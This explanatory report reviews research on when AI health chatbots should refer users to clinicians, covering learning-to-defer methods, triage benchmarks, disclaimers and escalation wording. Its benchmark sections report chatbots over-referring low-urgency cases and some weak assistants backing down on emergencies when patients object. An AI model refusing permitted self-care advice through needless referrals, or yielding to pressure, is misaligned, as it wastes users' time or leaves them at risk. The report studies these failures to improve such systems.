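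A health AI should not withhold a referral because the user might not follow it. If only half of users follow a referral, the unneeded visits and the prevented harm both fall by half, so the threshold for referring stays the same. This no longer holds if people learn to ignore the system after frequent false alarms, so developers should count that loss of trust among the harms of an unneeded referral.

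### What learning to defer assumes about the clinician

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that may abstain, or decline to answer. In the simplest version, described in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), abstaining carries a fixed penalty c, and the model answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident. Under the more general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the model abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 100 for missing a serious cause and 1 for abstaining, the model would hand over any case with a risk above 1%, which almost exactly matches the referral threshold.

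Unlike Chow's rule, learning to defer takes into account the person who receives the case after the model declines it. Mozannar and Sontag jointly train a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. When all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. For example, a model that is 80% likely to read an X-ray correctly should pass it to a radiologist who is 85% likely to do so, but keep it if the radiologist's chance is 70%.

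The joint training lets the classifier specialise. In one illustration, the expert classifies one group of cases perfectly, so a simple classifier does best by ignoring that group and concentrating on the other. This is sensible in a hospital, where the deferred X-ray goes straight to a radiologist. It could be dangerous in a chatbot, because a user who never reaches a doctor has only the model's answer, and the training may have made that answer weakest on the cases the model was supposed to hand over.

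The method also requires examples of the expert's past decisions, and a general chatbot has none from the bookkeeper's GP. Even with such examples, the expert's accuracy may change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. It outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, including chest X-rays, although the experts in those tests were simulated.

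*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as first improving with practice and then falling with fatigue, so each case the software refers affects how well the person handles later ones. An unneeded referral may therefore harm the next patient as well as waste a visit.

Learning to defer suits services with clinicians behind the software, such as the triage tool in the NHS App, because the service can pass on the case and learn what the clinician decided. A general chatbot has to make a less certain estimate of how likely the user is to get a better judgement in time if told to see a clinician.

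### Whether current models ask enough

A threshold is of little use if the system never gathers the facts that would change p. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models gather such facts, using ten models and 1,200 synthetic patients. The researchers, who work for Amazon, gave each model the role of a primary care assistant with 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Another model played the patient. The assistant could see the patient's record and medicines but had to ask about the current problem, in a conversation of up to 15 turns.

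Two further models marked each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with 3 as a pass. For triage quality, they considered whether the assistant asked targeted questions before acting, connected the symptoms sensibly and recommended the right level of care. Pass rates varied more between models on triage than on any other dimension, from 32% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate and two open-weight Qwen models had the lowest. General ability was a poor predictor of triage quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, passed 94% of conversations on clinical safety but only 36% on triage.

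The main failure was that assistants asked too few questions. Strong and weak assistants alike reliably escalated obvious emergencies, though the weakest sometimes backed down when the patient objected. They did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. For example, when a patient whose record mentioned suicidal thoughts and whose symptoms were getting worse asked to change pharmacy, many assistants simply made the change. Terse, stoic or sceptical patients also received worse triage, so assistants most often failed to get the missing information from the patients who volunteered least.

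The pass rates measure the quality of the process, not how many patients would have come to harm. They may also be somewhat too low, because the model judges gave triage scores about half a point lower than clinicians did on a sample of 75 conversations. The judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 84% of cases, compared with 70% agreement between individual clinicians. One concern is that the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two top-ranked models.

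*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why models act on too little information. The study tested models on multiple-choice medical questions after removing details needed for the right answer, adding an explicit option to abstain, or both. Removing the details had much less effect on the models' uncertainty than adding the option. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. The study used older models and exam questions, where nobody can ask the patient for the missing fact. Still, it suggests that models may not abstain when information is missing unless the designer has made abstaining one of the available answers.

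Vatanparvar and colleagues found that design also helped in conversation. They built a version of the assistant that asks patients targeted clinical screening questions before acting, even on administrative requests, and adjusts the screening to the patient's medical complexity. The average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.77 to 4.30 with Claude Sonnet 5. Switching between the two models without the new design made almost no difference. The researchers designed the assistant around failures the benchmark had exposed and scored it with the same rubric, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The result still supports building the missing-information trigger into the system instead of relying on the model to apply it unprompted.

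The form of the questions may also matter. In *ELICITED*, Zhu and colleagues had eleven models interview simulated patients based on real emergency department records. After two exchanges, every model had gathered about 19% of the facts the patient could report. After ten, the models had gathered 58% to 68% of the facts overall, but only 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medicines. Models that mixed specific questions with open ones tended to gather more facts, although the study doesn't establish that the open questions were the reason. An open question such as "What brings the pain on?" might have led the bookkeeper to mention her cough sooner.

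### Whether confidence falls when a model is badly wrong

Referring people whenever the model's confidence is low could replace the separate triggers only if confidence is lower when the model makes a dangerous mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They gave each model the same completed triage conversations and had it assign a probability to each of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, a hospital scale on which 1 is the most urgent. They took the highest of the five probabilities as the model's confidence. Severe under-triage meant assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient the hospital recorded as level 1 or 2.

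Most models with enough severe errors to compare were, on average, about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. The exceptions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident when they severely under-triaged a patient. A rule that refers patients only when the model is unsure would therefore miss many of the other models' most dangerous errors. Most of those models are smaller open-weight systems that a clinic or start-up might run cheaply.

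The result for the two stronger models is encouraging, but a lower average isn't yet enough to build a usable alarm. A developer would need a cut-off that catches most of the severe errors without flagging a large share of the correct answers, and averages can't show whether one exists. The hospital's labels are also imperfect. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the definition of mistriage, so in some of the apparent model errors, the nurse may have been wrong instead.

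The threshold formula has the same weakness, since it gives the wrong advice whenever the model's estimate of p is confidently wrong. Low confidence can be an extra reason to refer someone, but high confidence shouldn't cancel a red flag. When the bookkeeper mentions the cough, the system should refer her even if the model still puts the chance of a tension-type headache at 97%.

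## Missed and unnecessary referrals in tests of chatbots

A chatbot can recognise a red flag and still give the wrong advice about how soon someone should see a doctor. To measure how often this happens, researchers write short patient cases (vignettes), have doctors judge how urgent each one is, and compare the chatbot's advice with the doctors' judgement. In one 2026 test, a chatbot missed half of the emergencies, while in another, fifteen chatbots together missed about one in eighteen. Much of the difference comes from which emergencies the researchers chose and how they let the chatbots answer.

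### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's product, starting two days after its launch in January. The main test used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. Each of the 60 vignettes ran under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether family or friends played down the symptom, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, for a total of 960 responses.

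The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had already judged each vignette. They agreed on a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The main results come from the vignettes with a single correct level.

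| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% | – | 52% |

Each of the four emergency vignettes described either an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each time ChatGPT Health missed an emergency, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Its explanations often mentioned the danger and then gave a reason for reassurance, such as the asthma patient "still speaking in full sentences".

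After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that the chatbot had difficulty with cases that had an "element of time", where it misjudged how long a patient could wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

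The over-triage figure also comes from only four conditions: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 31 of 32 responses about the rectal bleeding, but in only 13 of 32 about the sore throat. Over-triage of these home-care cases fell from 95% to 34% when the message included test results and examination findings, which most people asking a chatbot at home don't have. An unneeded appointment about rectal bleeding is a much smaller error than telling someone with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day.

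### Reassurance from relatives, and crisis messages

The statement from family or friends is a form of minimisation, since it plays down the symptom without adding clinical information. It had a clear effect only in the borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted two levels. ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the statement and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. These counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.

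The danger to patients was smaller than either ratio suggests. In their published replies to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of the 40 changed answers moved towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted. In urgent cases with a single correct answer, under-triage was slightly lower with the reassuring statement (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. A relative's remark therefore made borderline advice less stable, but the test gives no evidence that it stopped the chatbot from recognising a clear emergency.

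Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect either, but the study found too few errors to rule out a large effect. The estimated odds of under-triage for Black patients ranged from about half to more than seven times those for white patients.

ChatGPT also failed to consistently show a safety banner, which can appear beneath a reply and links to the American suicide and crisis line. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. One reviewer thought this might be the study's most serious failure and asked for more cases. The researchers then tested seven scenarios in both versions, and the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses.

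The paper describes the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared more often for active suicidal thoughts without a method (23 of 96 responses) than for those with one (16 of 96). But all 23 came from one scenario and all 16 from another. Ramaswamy and colleagues also told the reviewer that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity. The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that the banner is unreliable than that it works backwards. A missing banner also didn't necessarily mean that the reply gave bad advice. In the original scenario, the triage advice was the same with or without the banner.

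### What remains of the 52% figure

A reviewer objected that the emergencies in the main test covered only two conditions and that most of the errors involved asthma, which accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The reviewer also doubted that the 960 responses counted as 960 independent tests, because changing the patient's race or gender rarely changed the answer. ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%, if the textbook ones are included. Neither that rate nor the main test's 52% estimates how often it misses emergencies in real use, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers included.

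In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised another objection, which was that the test forced the chatbot to answer by choosing a letter. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, without the added statements or changes of race and gender. They also varied the wording and the answer format but kept the medical facts the same. The results for the four emergency vignettes were as follows.

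| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The 50% figure almost matches the original result, but it makes the replies sound more alarming than they were. In every missed emergency, the models advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and usually that same day. When a patient with suspected ketoacidosis gave no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, sorted all the replies, including their own, into the four levels. They were instructed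 to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached, so they recorded the ketoacidosis advice as a miss.

Free text sometimes makes the results look better. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using their own asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0–24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in every attempt when they could answer freely. The first version of the paper concluded that natural conversation improves a chatbot's triage. The current version withdraws that claim because the larger experiment found the opposite.

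The re-analysis could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. The chatbots also gave new replies in each format, so differences in results between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring.

The format doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's worst errors, however. The asthma message with measurements showed low oxygen, a peak flow well below the patient's best and slightly raised carbon dioxide, yet ChatGPT Health failed to recommend emergency care in 13 of 16 responses. The six other models, which received the same prompt and had to choose from the same letters, recommended it every time. They also recommended it every time for ketoacidosis with laboratory results, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 5 of 16 responses. These two vignettes account for 18 of its 33 misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier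 AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, missed no emergencies on the same benchmark when the message included objective data.

The other 15 misses all came from the asthma vignette without measurements, where the right answer is less certain. The six other models also advised less than emergency care in 8 of 12 attempts. A physician co-author who audited the re-analysis disagreed with the emergency label for both asthma vignettes. The objection is more persuasive for the version without measurements, because in the other version Ramaswamy and colleagues could point to the carbon dioxide and peak flow as signs of impending respiratory failure.

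An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making a recommendation from one prompt. This defence is reasonable when the message leaves out a glucose reading, but weak when it already contains the readings that make the case an emergency. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it updates the model continuously, so the errors from January may not appear in the current product.

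Ramaswamy and colleagues argued instead that real users would get worse advice, because their messages are less complete and less organised than the vignettes. That is also plausible, but real users can answer questions from the chatbot, which the study didn't allow. Neither side has tested its claim on conversations with patients.

The strongest remaining finding, though narrow, is that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but often told patients whose serious condition was still developing to wait, even when it had been given the warning signs.

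### The same cases as a quiz and as a conversation

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared quiz answers with conversational ones on a much larger set of cases. Its 914 cases came from five sources, including posts on a Reddit medical forum, test conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. Twenty emergency physicians judged most of the cases, with five rating each one. Twelve models answered every case in two ways. In the quiz, a model had to choose one of the four levels. In the conversation, it replied as it would to a user, and another model judged how much urgency the reply conveyed.

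On the 527 cases with one clear answer, all twelve models under-triaged more often and over-triaged less often in conversation than in the quiz. The table shows results for five of the models. Each figure is a share of all 527 cases, not just the emergencies.

| Model | Under-triage, quiz | Under-triage, conversation | Over-triage, quiz | Over-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
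| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the right level in 77.2% of cases in both formats, but its under-triage more than doubled, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Five models were significantly more accurate in conversation, mainly because their softer replies suited the many non-urgent cases.

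In emergencies, the replies often began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and only later listed the signs that someone should go to the emergency department. Suppose the man with the swollen calf is now breathless, and the chatbot first tells him to call his GP in the morning, then four paragraphs later says to call an ambulance for breathlessness. The reply contains the right advice, but he has to read that far and realise that the warning already applies to him.

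People ask chatbots for advice in their own words and receive several paragraphs back. Testing a model with multiple-choice questions shows whether it can identify an emergency, but not whether its ordinary replies make the emergency clear. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best multiple-choice score of the twelve models tested, but five others were more accurate in conversation.

The scoring has the same weakness as in the re-analysis, because a judge has to reduce a conditional plan to one level. Linzmayer and colleagues checked the judge against two people on 132 replies. It agreed with them in 75–84% of cases, while the two people agreed with each other in 73%, so the judge was about as consistent as a person, but people were not very consistent. The physicians also disagreed substantially about 217 of the 667 cases they rated. This third of the cases had no clear correct answer for a chatbot to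 match, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues found a very different balance of errors when they tested 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases. Their 112 vignettes were split evenly across four levels, from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model then rewrote each one as a long message from the patient or a relative, with every fact needed to choose the right level.

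The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. Because they differed widely from one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. They made 786 errors across all urgency levels, and in 763 of these they rated the case more urgent than it was. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, rating 19.6% of them correctly. Doctors also found the middle urgency levels harder. In a separate exercise with 50 clinicians, two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63% of the time on average, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time.

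The missed emergencies resemble the asthma errors. The chatbots often described a person who could no longer eat, stay safe or look after children, and then recommended assessment within 24–48 hours because the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. In both studies, the chatbots seem to have given more weight to the absence of one well-known danger sign than to the presence of several less familiar ones. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, and ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on the same vignette.

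When the researchers removed the triage definitions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots still recommended immediate help in 96.2% of emergencies, so free text doesn't always weaken urgent advice. One likely reason is that a single sentence leaves no room for a mild opening. Another is that the judge in this test scored the most urgent action in the reply, while the judges in the re-analysis scored the main one. Psychiatric emergencies may also be easier to recognise from a complete written account.

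### The trade-off between the two errors

Across the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer psychiatric emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more (correlation −0.73). GPT-5.4 caught all 28 emergencies but correctly classified only 2 of the 28 cases that needed assessment within a week. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B missed 8 emergencies but did far better than GPT-5.4 on cases that needed assessment within 24–48 hours.

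Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. To test this, they gave each chatbot a fixed rule for converting its answers. A rule might treat every "within a week" as "routine". They then applied the rules to newly worded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots they could retest caught fewer emergencies. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar cases, but it suggests that many of the errors came from a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to see which patients were sicker. Developers can correct a threshold much more easily than a gap in medical knowledge.

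Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, show how easily a model's threshold for recommending a professional moves. They rebuilt medical dialogues so that the patient reveals information in up to three stages, and tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. The correct response at each stage was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. The models answered once without instructions and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. Below, "missed care" means failing to recommend a professional when the patient needed one, and "unnecessary care" means recommending one when the model should have suggested self-care or asked a question first.

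| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47.3% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

The same short instruction made Mistral Large 3 much more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious. A company could therefore change, perhaps unintentionally, how many people its chatbot sends to a doctor by editing one line of hidden instructions.

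The models' most common weakness was not asking for more information when the patient had not yet said enough. They asked in only 19.0% of their replies to such patients without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The lack of questions matches the shortage in PatientAgentBench and helps to explain the high rates of unnecessary care. Some of those referrals might have proved right after another question or two, so they are milder errors than sending someone with a cold to a doctor.

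The exact percentages in CARE-Bench may be inaccurate, partly because GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and classified every reply, including its own. On a sample of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with its classifications 95% of the time and a stricter reviewer agreed 85% of the time. A length limit may also have cut off the advice in up to 9% of replies, and it affected wordy models most.

### Why neither error rate can rank two chatbots

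If chatbots were ranked only by missed cases, one that refers everyone would come first. Even when the rates of both missed cases and unnecessary referrals are known, which chatbot is better depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many users are seriously ill.

Suppose two chatbots each advise 1,000 people. The cautious one misses 5% of the people who need a doctor and refers 50% of those who don't. The sparing one misses 20% and refers 10%. Each unneeded visit counts as a loss of 1 unit, as in the calculation of the referral threshold.

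| People who need a doctor | Cost of a missed case | Total cost, cautious chatbot | Total cost, sparing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 missed and 490 unneeded visits: 590 | 4 missed and 98 unneeded visits: 498 |
| 20 | 200 | 1 missed and 490 unneeded visits: 690 | 4 missed and 98 unneeded visits: 898 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 missed and 450 unneeded visits: 950 | 20 missed and 90 unneeded visits: 2,090 |

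The sparing chatbot does better in the first row and the cautious one does better in the other two, although each chatbot's error rates are the same in every row. A general chatbot that gets many questions about mild symptoms could therefore reasonably use a different referral threshold from a service for patients who have just left hospital. Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of emergencies than ordinary use does. Half of the 527 clear cases in AcuityBench are emergencies, so its overall error rates would not apply to ordinary use.

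Sometimes one chatbot is better than another regardless of whether missed or unnecessary referrals are considered worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both caught all 28 psychiatric emergencies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed more cases correctly at each of the other three levels of urgency. With only 28 cases at each level, some of that difference may be due to chance.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have released several since. A newer model isn't necessarily better at triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer version in each of four model families, and overall accuracy rose in two families and fell in two. The share of emergencies caught rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in one. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on emergency department records,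 and both still severely under-triaged some patients.

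## How to write and time an escalation prompt

An escalation prompt is a message that tells the user to seek professional care, from whom and how soon. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" describes the system but doesn't tell the user what to do. A refusal ends the discussion without telling the user where to get help. In a handover, the service passes the case to a person, as the NHS App's triage tool can. A general chatbot can't do this, so whether the user reaches a doctor depends largely on how the chatbot words the prompt.

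### The parts of a prompt

Suppose the chatbot answers her message about the cough with "If your headaches persist or worsen, consider consulting a healthcare professional." They have already persisted for five weeks, so she can't tell whether the condition has been met. A usable version would be:

> Please see your GP this week. Your headaches have kept coming back for five weeks and coughing now brings them on, and a doctor should check that change. I can't examine your eyes or arrange a scan. Ring the surgery when it opens tomorrow and say, "I've had headaches for five weeks, and now they start when I cough." If nobody there can see you this week, call 111. Go to an emergency department straight away if a headache reaches full force within five minutes, or if you become confused or weak in an arm or leg.

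| Part | In this prompt | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, in the user's own facts | Five weeks, and now the cough | She takes it for a stock warning |
| Type of care | A GP | She asks an optician about her screen |
| Deadline | This week | She waits to see if it passes |
| First step | A phone call tomorrow, with a sentence to say | The receptionist hears "headaches" and books a routine slot |
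| Alternative | 111 | She gives up when the surgery is full |
| Safety-netting | Sudden pain, confusion or weakness | She sits through an emergency because her appointment is on Thursday |

The deadline is the hardest part to write. NICE doesn't give one for this red flag, so a designer has to agree on it with clinicians in advance.

The instruction comes first because people may not read to the end, which was also the risk with the emergency replies in AcuityBench. The sentence about eyes and scans serves as a useful disclaimer because it states a limit that matters for this symptom, which gives her a reason to go.

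Clinicians who specialise in suicide risk have arrived at similar requirements. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide from Spring Health, a mental health company, for scoring chatbots. To get the top mark for guiding users to human care, a reply must offer specific crisis services, encourage professional help and address whatever is stopping the user from seeking it. A reply loses marks if it lists too many services for the user to take in. Clinicians who applied the whole guide to 90 simulated conversations mostly agreed with one another (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement makes the guide a consistent measure of what clinicians consider a good reply, but it doesn't show that such replies get more people into care.

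Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should prompt them to seek care, how soon and from whom. It belongs in self-care advice as well as in referrals. The chatbot's first reply to the bookkeeper set no time limit on self-care. It could have told her to see a GP if the headaches were still returning after a few weeks, or if anything new began to set them off. She would then have had a reason to mention the cough as soon as she noticed it. "Come back if it gets worse" is much weaker, because she wouldn't know which changes count as worse.

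The best place for an escalation prompt is in the reply to the message that shows the user needs care. A chatbot can't reliably predict which message will be the last, so the user may close the app before seeing a prompt saved for the end of the conversation. If one more answer could change the advice from a GP visit to emergency care, the chatbot can ask for it in the same reply: "See your GP this week. Have you had any weakness or trouble speaking? If so, call an ambulance now."

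### Whether the loss of disclaimers matters

Chatbots used to include medical disclaimers more often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of replies with a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

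Sharma and colleagues' baseline is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were poorly targeted. They appeared in 80.7% of its replies about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety. For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its replies, depending on the type of image, so the average for the four 2025 models would be about 10% even if the other three included none.

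The count also left out sentences advising the user to consult a doctor, which matter most for referral. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted those sentences. In July 2025 four models answered 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors, and 97% of the 908 replies advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, told users outright to see a professional in 89% of its replies. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. Models had largely stopped describing their own limits but still sent people to doctors.

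The models may have referred too many people to clinicians. All four used more urgent wording for more urgent cases, which is encouraging. But raters had judged 77 of the 227 questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. The totals imply that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 each gave a plain or urgent referral for at least 50 of these. Reis also scored each reply by the strongest advice anywhere in it, so a closing line about seeing a doctor counted as much as an opening one.

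Evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is limited and mixed. Reis cites one experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a clinician, and other work in which disclaimers had little effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding warning with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each explaining one risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who didn't. Cards written specifically about health lowered trust more than general ones.

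The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence scores were 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the generic line, a difference that could be due to chance. For someone with a headache, this result matters more than the small drop in general trust, because trusting chatbots a little less doesn't tell her whether to ring her GP. The experiment also measured attitudes rather than visits to doctors, and it kept each card on the screen for at least five seconds, a delay few commercial products would impose. Every participant saw either the cards or the generic line, so the results can't show whether the line works better than no message at all.

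A generic warning might backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that chatbots often repeat the same disclaimer whatever the topic or risk, and suggests that users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

The disappearance of "I'm not a doctor" therefore matters less than it would seem from the percentages, provided a specific prompt replaces it. It matters more in replies that recommend self-care, where nothing else reminds the user that no clinician has looked at the case. Even in those replies, "I'm going only on what you've typed, and I don't know your blood pressure" would help the user more than the old disclaimer.

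### Whether people follow the advice

The best-known trial of an automated prompt, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), took place on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. It randomised 39,450 new users as they joined. Software and human moderators then identified 1,580 whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use one. Those who hesitated could pick a reason from a menu and read a reply of two or three sentences. For example, someone afraid that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

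A follow-up message asked participants whether they had used any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had, or about one extra person for every 11 offered the treatment. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person in 23. The results are self-reported, usually within a day, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. The question about likelihood, which the control group never saw, may also have caused part of the effect.

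The app's timing is worth copying. As soon as a user's answers indicated high risk, the app stopped asking questions and showed the list of services. It let people who said they were very likely to use a service continue without any persuasion, because more text could only have slowed them down.

Koko didn't try to answer people who thought they weren't in danger, because the software couldn't know whether they were wrong. Among people with physical symptoms, that belief may be the most common reason for not seeking care. A Dutch trial modelled on Koko's did try to address it. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of calling the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not calling, most often "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". One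 group then read a message tailored to their reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, while the other read the helpline's standard advice.

The tailored message did no better than the standard text. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the standard group. The tailored group said they were more likely to call later, but nobody could check whether they called.

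Both figures are high, though, for people who had just said they were unlikely to call. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's self-test go on to its contact page. In the trial, both groups had to name their reason for holding back, and both ended on a screen with only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The question or the button may have had more effect than the prose. The trial can't confirm this, because both groups got the question and the button, and the participants had volunteered.

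People don't reliably follow referrals from humans either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom American crisis-line workers referred to health care in 2006 and 2007. Of these callers, 41.9% followed through. The rate was 59.6% among those with insurance and 35.6% among those without, so a prompt that names only care the user can't afford will often fail, however well it is written.

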